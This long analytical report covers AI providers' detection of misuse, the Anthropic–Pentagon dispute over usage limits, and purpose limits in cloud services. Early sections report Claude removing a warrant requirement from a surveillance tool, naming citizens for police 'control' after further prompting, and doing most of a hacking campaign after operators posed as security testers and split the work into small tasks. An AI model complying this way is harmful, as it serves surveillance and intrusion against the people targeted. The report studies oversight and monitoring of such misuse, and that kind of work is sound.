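The case from Mali comes closest to the intelligence analyst who asks for a table of contacts. An independent consultant working for the country's intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. An officer can enter any phone number and get a written dossier. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

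Anthropic could see all this because the consultant needed Claude to design and write the software. The finished platform runs on the agency's own machines and uses a different model to write the dossiers, so they never reach Anthropic. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that this didn't affect the platform.

Chinese security offices also revealed who they were by asking Claude to fill in government templates and to play an analyst serving the state. One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. These admissions were more useful to investigators than to Claude, which did not consistently refuse. In one case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the police to "control". In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

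The surveillance cases in the 2026 report come from China, Iran, Mali and a commercial surveillance vendor, and none describes an agency that used Claude under a negotiated government contract. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China or Iran. An agency with a contract has no need to hide its location, and it can do its paperwork somewhere else.

### Hackers who posed as security testers

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. After a ten-day investigation, it attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published the case that November. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences, and they had split the attack into small technical tasks. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps.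 The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

A real security tester does much the same work with the network owner's consent, and Claude had no way to check whether these owners had consented. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually exposed the group, which at its peak made thousands of requests, often several a second. But a pattern like this takes time to build, and some of the break-ins succeeded before the group was exposed.

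Google Threat Intelligence Group describes another hacking group that used the pretext of a security audit. Verified access for security researchers would screen out some impostors, but not a real researcher who also commits crimes. One extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a provider checking this person's background would have found a genuine record of security research.

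Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses someone else's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to a model. The provider's records therefore linked the requests to the keys' rightful owners. The hacker gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people associated with a political movement.

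Permitted and forbidden uses are even harder to tell apart when nobody has attacked anything yet. Anthropic found that a group in China, including two university students, was using Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and testing the results on copies in the group's own lab. Defensive researchers do the same. But the group was also trying to break into foreign government networks and had compromised several organisations, so Anthropic didn't have to judge it by the lab work alone.

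### Propaganda that reads like ordinary politics

A Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote shops. A sincere supporter could have written any of the political posts. The rule against covert influence depends on who is behind the posts and whether they hide their involvement.

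Investigators therefore look mainly at the people and their behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. In August 2026, OpenAI described how a few promotional posts had led it to a much larger operation. Users in Russia had asked ChatGPT to write comments promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel, and to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translation had kept a Slavic word for traffic light.

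ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles or its index ranking countries by sovereignty. Someone who read only the exchanges with ChatGPT would have seen advertisements for a think tank, and would have had to visit the website to discover that the think tank was a sham.

OpenAI caught other operations when users asked ChatGPT to edit their internal paperwork. In the tariffs case, users asked it to edit work reports and described their own social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help editing status reports on covert operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

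The operation that OpenAI rated as having the widest reach of any it had disrupted left even less propaganda in its records. In October 2026, the company banned accounts behind the operation, a Russian-run research centre in Latin America, and placed it in the second-highest of six categories for how far influence campaigns spread. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they worked for Russians.

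Judging actors instead of text also puts legitimate critics at risk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments about data centres and tariffs. Many Americans sincerely oppose new data centres, which OpenAI needs. When a provider has a stake in the debate, outsiders should expect it to publish its evidence about who ran the accounts. OpenAI did so in some detail for the tariffs campaign, but admitted it couldn't establish exactly which institution the users worked for.

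### Copying a model through ordinary questions

In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. This is a standard technique when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

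Fixing a program and explaining each step is one of the most common requests Claude receives. The request looks the same whether the answer ends up in a student's homework or in a rival's training data. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can be detected when thousands of accounts send variations of the same request, often with shared payment details or network connections. Anthropic says it uses these patterns to trace groups of accounts to one organisation rather than banning them one at a time.

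The largest campaign Anthropic has measured ran from May to July 2026 and involved more than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged roughly 800 a day, a rate that a busy software team using a few AI agents could also reach. The accounts were much easier to distinguish as a group, and many of their requests contained the same fixed instruction.

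High volume is a reliable sign of distillation because distilling a model takes a great many answers. Google (2026) also reports that private companies around the world frequently try to extract its models' abilities.

Even in distillation cases, the requests themselves can be innocent. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers were asking real questions for their own reasons. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic learned of this surveillance only because Moonshot had redirected the request.

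A company can also buy a model's answers to train on. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. SenseTime didn't need to send those requests itself, so its own account activity couldn't reveal the copying.

Bans have not ended the practice. When Anthropic closed the first pool of accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. All three companies that Anthropic named in February appear again in its September report.

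### Why the cases can't give a detection rate

Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical misuse. Every published case left a signal that the company noticed, understood and was willing to describe. Threat reports include some of the forbidden uses that companies caught and none that they missed, so the twelve cases in the table can't be used to estimate the detection rate, which is the share of all forbidden uses that companies catch.

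This selection also affects which signals seem important. Customers who state their aims are easier to catch, so stated intent will be common among published cases even if most offenders never state theirs. Companies also look harder for some kinds of misuse than others. Most of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams or covert influence, which may reflect what the company's investigators look for as much as what its users do. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, but skilled operators may be both better at reaching people and harder to find.

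Cases discovered by outsiders give some idea of what providers miss. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report through tips, one from investigators who track the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Journalists exposed the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. Researchers could estimate a rough detection rate by collecting every case that outsiders uncovered independently and checking what share the provider already knew about. The estimate would cover only the kinds of misuse that outsiders can see.

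A company can also compare two detection methods to estimate how many forbidden uses it has missed. Suppose one method finds 40 forbidden uses and the other finds 30, with 10 found by both. The second method caught a quarter of what the first one found. If the two work independently, the second method's 30 finds are about a quarter of the total, which suggests 120 forbidden uses, of which the company has caught 60. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some forbidden uses leave no trace for either method, which is the problem when permitted and forbidden uses share the same outputs.

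Planted test accounts would give more direct evidence. A trusted outside team could simulate forbidden projects without telling the provider's investigators which accounts it was using. If the investigators caught all 59 of 59 independent tests, the provider could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar projects. But testers have examples only of fraudsters whom providers have already caught, so their tests may not resemble the projects that escape detection. And if a test account sends exactly what a lawful customer would send, the provider will catch it only as often as it wrongly flags lawful customers.

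An independent auditor could instead investigate a random sample of accounts that the provider never flagged. The sample would have to be large, because forbidden uses are rare. If one account in 10,000 is breaking a rule, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no rule-breakers. Auditors would do better to concentrate on customers with the means to do serious harm, such as those that hold records on millions of people. They would also need access to those customers' files.

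Anthropic's 2026 report gives no results from planted accounts or independent audits. Hussain and Vincent's outside test of ChatGPT measured whether the model would answer, not whether OpenAI would catch a customer. The closest Anthropic's report comes to a systematic sample is a review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. The review found about 35 biology research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. Because it covered a defined group over a fixed period, it is better evidence of how common worrying work is than a collection of striking cases. But it included only activity that Anthropic had already linked to those institutions.

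## What happened when the US military was the customer?

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude under a negotiated contract, unlike any agency in the surveillance cases in Anthropic's threat report. It used the model on networks that Anthropic couldn't see, under a usage policy tailored to military work. In 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop the last two limits in that policy. The lawsuits that followed revealed evidence of how much a provider knows about a military customer's use of its model.

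### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. An order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) mentions Claude's use in various military operations. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Most of these details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 27 ruling in one of two cases that Anthropic brought.

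The Department's version of the usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks without a human decision.

Permitted and forbidden uses share outputs under both limits. The analyst's table of contacts shows this for surveillance. For weapons, a model that finds a missile launcher in a photograph returns the same coordinates whether an officer checks them or a weapon acts on them immediately.

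In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

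At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, labelling it a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence contracts. Hegseth warned that he might instead treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

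Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two statutes. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, the Department's chief negotiator emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

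### Each side's reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't resolve the surveillance objection, because Anthropic's complaint was that the law permits too much.

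The Department held that officials, not suppliers, decide how the military fights within the law. Amodei accepted this in general and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may rule out a whole category of use in advance.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memorandum dated March 2 that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if it believed that someone had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would reasonably dislike having to call the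 company during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access can endanger operations even if nobody intends sabotage (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a sensible concern for any army that depends on one model. But it applies to other AI vendors too, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's position was that Anthropic differed from other vendors because the Department no longer trusted it.

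### What Anthropic could see

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards were much weaker. A monitoring program recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

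According to the court, neither side disputed these facts. The court called the Department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used Claude, nor could it see the Department's prompts. Once a model was in place, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Replacing it meant training a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

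Most of this evidence came from Anthropic executives, who had a strong interest in showing that the company had no control. But the Department, which operates the systems and had strong reason to contradict the executives, offered no evidence that they were wrong.

The same facts that cleared Anthropic of the sabotage charge also showed that it could not verify that the military was following its limits. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued in the appeals case, too, that it had no "kill switch" and no access after deployment. The argument worked in California. On March 17 Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. A week later he dropped the claim in his next declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government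 eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". But without access, Anthropic also had no means of its own to discover whether the Department had broken either limit, for example by building a database of Americans. The court record contains no finding that it had.

Access to the risk scores would have helped only a little, because a score based on the prompt can't distinguish between uses that share a prompt. Still, a sudden rise in the number of high scores might have justified asking the Department what had changed.

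### The question about Venezuela

Asking questions also carried a risk, however. Michael's memorandum counted it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned, during active military operations, how the military was using Claude. He later specified that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a supplier of operational software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the supplier as Palantir, a data analysis company, and said that Anthropic had raised concerns about how the military used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

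Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department, before the designations, that Anthropic did not object to this use. Michael identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and he wrote in his own memorandum that the existing contract clearly permitted it.

A provider without logs can learn how its model is used only from people who have that information, such as contractors, officials and journalists. In this case, the government used a single inquiry about a use the contract allowed as part of its evidence that Anthropic was a threat, which gives other suppliers a good reason not to ask how their models are used.

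### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

On February 27, as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI asked the government to offer other AI companies the same terms and said Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

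OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI relies on how it deploys the model to enforce its limits. It supplies the model only through the cloud, so the Department never receives a copy to run on a drone or other device in the field. It runs its own safety classifiers and can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved, with the engineers working alongside the Department. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. It also says other companies have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

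The written limits are narrower than the headline ones. The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. On March 2, OpenAI and the Department added a term that the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The term covers personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

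### Can OpenAI verify its limits?

In a February 27 memo to his employees, which The Information published on March 4, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the California court. The phrase alone proves little, because he was writing about a rival only hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his own company, but there is a good argument for it. OpenAI's two main limits depend on whether a person will check the model's answer before anyone acts on it, and on where the data given to the model came from. A model can't determine either fact, and neither can a classifier that reads the same exchange.

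An officer might upload drone footage and ask the model to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to be rocket launchers. The use is permitted if officers examine each vehicle before approving an attack, but it may be forbidden if a program passes the top five straight to a weapon, even though the footage, request and ranking are the same.

OpenAI's best reply is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only contract doesn't provide. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre. Cloud-only deployment works much like the visible features that SALT II required on tanker aircraft, because the form of the product makes it unfit for the forbidden use. OpenAI can also verify where its model runs because it hosts the model itself.

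The protection is incomplete, though. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's other case, describes an autonomous use in which a model identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike. A model in the cloud could take all three steps over a working data link without being on the weapon, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

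The surveillance limit has a similar weakness. A million phone locations bought from a data broker can look the same as a million gathered under a court order. A classifier could detect American phone numbers and addresses, and a large number of them would be useful evidence if the user had no obvious reason to hold them. But the clause forbids intentional surveillance, and the intent requirement makes a violation harder to verify because the Department could reply that the Americans' records had come in alongside those of foreign targets.

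| OpenAI's limit | What decides whether the use is permitted | What OpenAI can observe |
|---|---|---|
| No models on devices in the field | Where the model runs | This directly, because it hosts the model |
| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Who uses the service | Which accounts have access, but not who later receives the results |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons | Whether a person decides before an attack | Requests and answers, but not what happens next |
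| No intentional surveillance of Americans | Whose data it is, how the Department got it and why it wants it | Sometimes the nationality, rarely the source or the reason |

The cleared staff could fill some of these gaps, since they can ask who reviews the target list and a classifier can't. How much this adds depends on what the Department shows them and what they may report to colleagues without clearances, and OpenAI explains neither. The engineers are also there to help the customer, and people whose job is to make a system succeed are poorly placed to inspect it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and warfare, who describes company engineers working "in lockstep" with the Department to build systems for surveillance and targeting.

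OpenAI can therefore verify more than Anthropic could, and its claim is well founded as to where the model runs. But OpenAI depends largely on what the Department chooses to tell it about human review and the source of data.

### The contracts The Intercept obtained

Outsiders have had trouble checking even what the agreements say. The news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. They cover agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies promised to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

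Google's terms for classified networks are still not public. When Biddle reported on the documents in September 2026, the government had released a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment but not the other companies' equivalents. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare Google's limits with OpenAI's, or tell from the released documents whether Google had kept any.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down the military's requests. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same label. OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Its spokesperson said that the document containing it appeared to be an earlier draft, that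 OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not include it.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

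The available evidence doesn't settle which version is in force, but it does show that the Department wanted the language. One possible innocent reason is that a model that refuses ordinary military questions is of little use to an army. However, a model that refuses less would also block fewer forbidden uses, and OpenAI presents its control over such safeguards as the main advantage of its agreement.

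### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order, while the Department was still using Claude. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military used AI tools in the war and says humans make the final calls. One of the tools was Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

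A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

In June, more than three months after the war began, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. He also said that a human makes the final decision. Like everyone else, he was waiting for the investigation. His uncertainty is consistent with the facts the California court later accepted, because Anthropic had no prompts or logs to consult.

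The strike is not evidence that the Department broke Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons, because the rule allowed the use if an officer approved the target, however bad the intelligence was. But "a human decides" can mean careful thought or almost none. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had split the targets equally and worked around the clock, each would have had at most about 14 minutes per target. Planners may have reviewed many targets well before the war. A model's answers would be the same whether officers reviewed the targets carefully or barely looked at them.

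### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority over cases under one of the statutes. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under that statute while it considered the case. The other court, in California, had blocked the government's actions in March, and in August it ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The two statutes define a supply chain risk similarly, but the differences in wording mattered to the cases.

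| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
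| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that states its terms openly. She also doubted the government's sincerity. Michael had written his risk assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and the record contained no discussion of less drastic measures. The government had also since worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive settings. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish the company for criticising them in public. She noted that the Department was free to choose a different AI supplier.

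The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law far more broadly. It decided that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). It found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The majority also thought it reasonable for Hegseth to break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

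On the "kill switch", the majority accepted less of Anthropic's defence than Lin had. Anthropic decides through training how each new version of Claude will behave, and the Department can't keep using an old version forever. The D.C. Circuit added that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The California record describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. At the May hearing, Judge Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

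Lin and the majority disagreed in large part because they looked at different safeguards. Lin focused on what Anthropic could do to a model already in use, and the majority on what it could put into the next one, so both descriptions can be true. But training is a poor way to enforce the two limits in dispute. A version of Claude trained to refuse mass surveillance of Americans would have to infer the purpose of each request, sometimes wrongly, and so would refuse some lawful intelligence work. Such refusals would add to the majority's worry, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

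### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" and therefore concluded that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk. The case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mistakenly reports the opposite.

Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk "if it is willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Department considers unreasonable. The passage appears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a supplier is a national security risk because it can enforce such limits, but if it couldn't,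 it would have only the customer's word that they would be followed.

OpenAI hosts the model, controls the classifiers and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It therefore seems to have more power to deny the Department a working model than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted the lawful-purposes clause. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation.

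Refusing the clause is expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions. A smaller supplier might not survive such losses, so it would have good reason to accept the clause even if it objected to the uses.

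Both rulings can stand for now. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but her decision doesn't affect the designation under the 2018 law. Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support of a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by November 20. On that date, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels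 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

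## How have purpose limits worked in cloud services and government databases?

The Pentagon dispute went through two courts without anyone establishing whether the military had kept to Anthropic's limits. Purpose limits on older technologies have a longer record. A recorded phone call is the same file whether a spy agency keeps it for one investigation or for mass surveillance, and a search for a name returns the same messages whatever the searcher's purpose. Even so, journalists, auditors and state officials have caught people breaking purpose limits on cloud storage, intelligence databases and police cameras.

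### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its sources described a system built to take in a million calls an hour from Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft had already looked for misuse by the Israeli military and missed this. In May 2025 it said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. The company also acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers. Files on Azure are stored on Microsoft's machines, but the company has promised its customers not to look inside them.

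After The Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft confirmed that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. According to Calcalist, the review examined company records, financial statements, contracts and internal correspondence, but not Unit 8200's data. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" The Guardian's report. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes two examples, which are how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

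Neither fact proves surveillance, since a defence ministry might also store satellite images or payroll backups in a Dutch data centre. The storage figures became useful evidence because The Guardian had already reported what the files contained and where they were stored, and Microsoft's records matched part of that report. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

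On September 25, Microsoft cut off specific cloud storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It acted on partial evidence, before the review had finished. A company can do this when its terms let it suspend a customer, though a court would probably have wanted more evidence.

Microsoft's decision came 50 days after the first report. By then the data had apparently left the Netherlands, within days of the August report, according to extracts from The Guardian's later coverage published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Lawfare notes that Israeli officials told local media the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data beforehand, with no harm to operations. Those officials had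 an obvious reason to play down the damage, but nothing Microsoft has published contradicts them. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

### What Google agreed to in Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus. Before signing, Google received a confidential internal report on the risks. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes it as evidence that Google knew it could not control how Israel's government and military would use the service. The Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* summarises the finding as Google being unable to "fully monitor or prevent" harmful use. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher who reviewed the documents,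 has argued that Google's knowledge could make it legally liable.

In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Google spokesperson said that the ministries using its commercial cloud agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But The Intercept (2024) reported that contract documents and an internal email indicated that Nimbus does not run under Google's general terms, which forbid uses that lead to injury, death or loss of rights.

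Leaked terms go further, barring the companies from restricting how Israeli agencies and military units use the service and from suspending access even over a breach of the companies' terms, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The companies also reportedly agreed to alert Israel's government, through signals hidden in payments to it, whenever they had to give Israeli data to a foreign court or investigator. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

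If the leaked terms are accurate, Google could do much less than Microsoft in response to a newspaper investigation like The Guardian's. Google could conclude from its billing records that a customer had probably broken its policy, but would have no right to cut the customer off. Amazon accepted the same terms, which may help explain why Unit 8200 reportedly wanted to move to Amazon, although nobody has shown that the Nimbus contract would cover the unit's data.

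No published investigation of Nimbus has examined the customers' files, so the absence of a proven breach is weak evidence that the customers complied.

### How the FBI must justify a search

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect the messages and calls of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI receives part of the collection, covering about 3.7% of the targets in 2024, and agents can search that part for an American's name, phone number or email address.

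An FBI search is lawful only if it meets a three-part test, as DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) explains. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search to avoid returning much else. The first part is purely a purpose limit, while the second and third give an auditor something to check.

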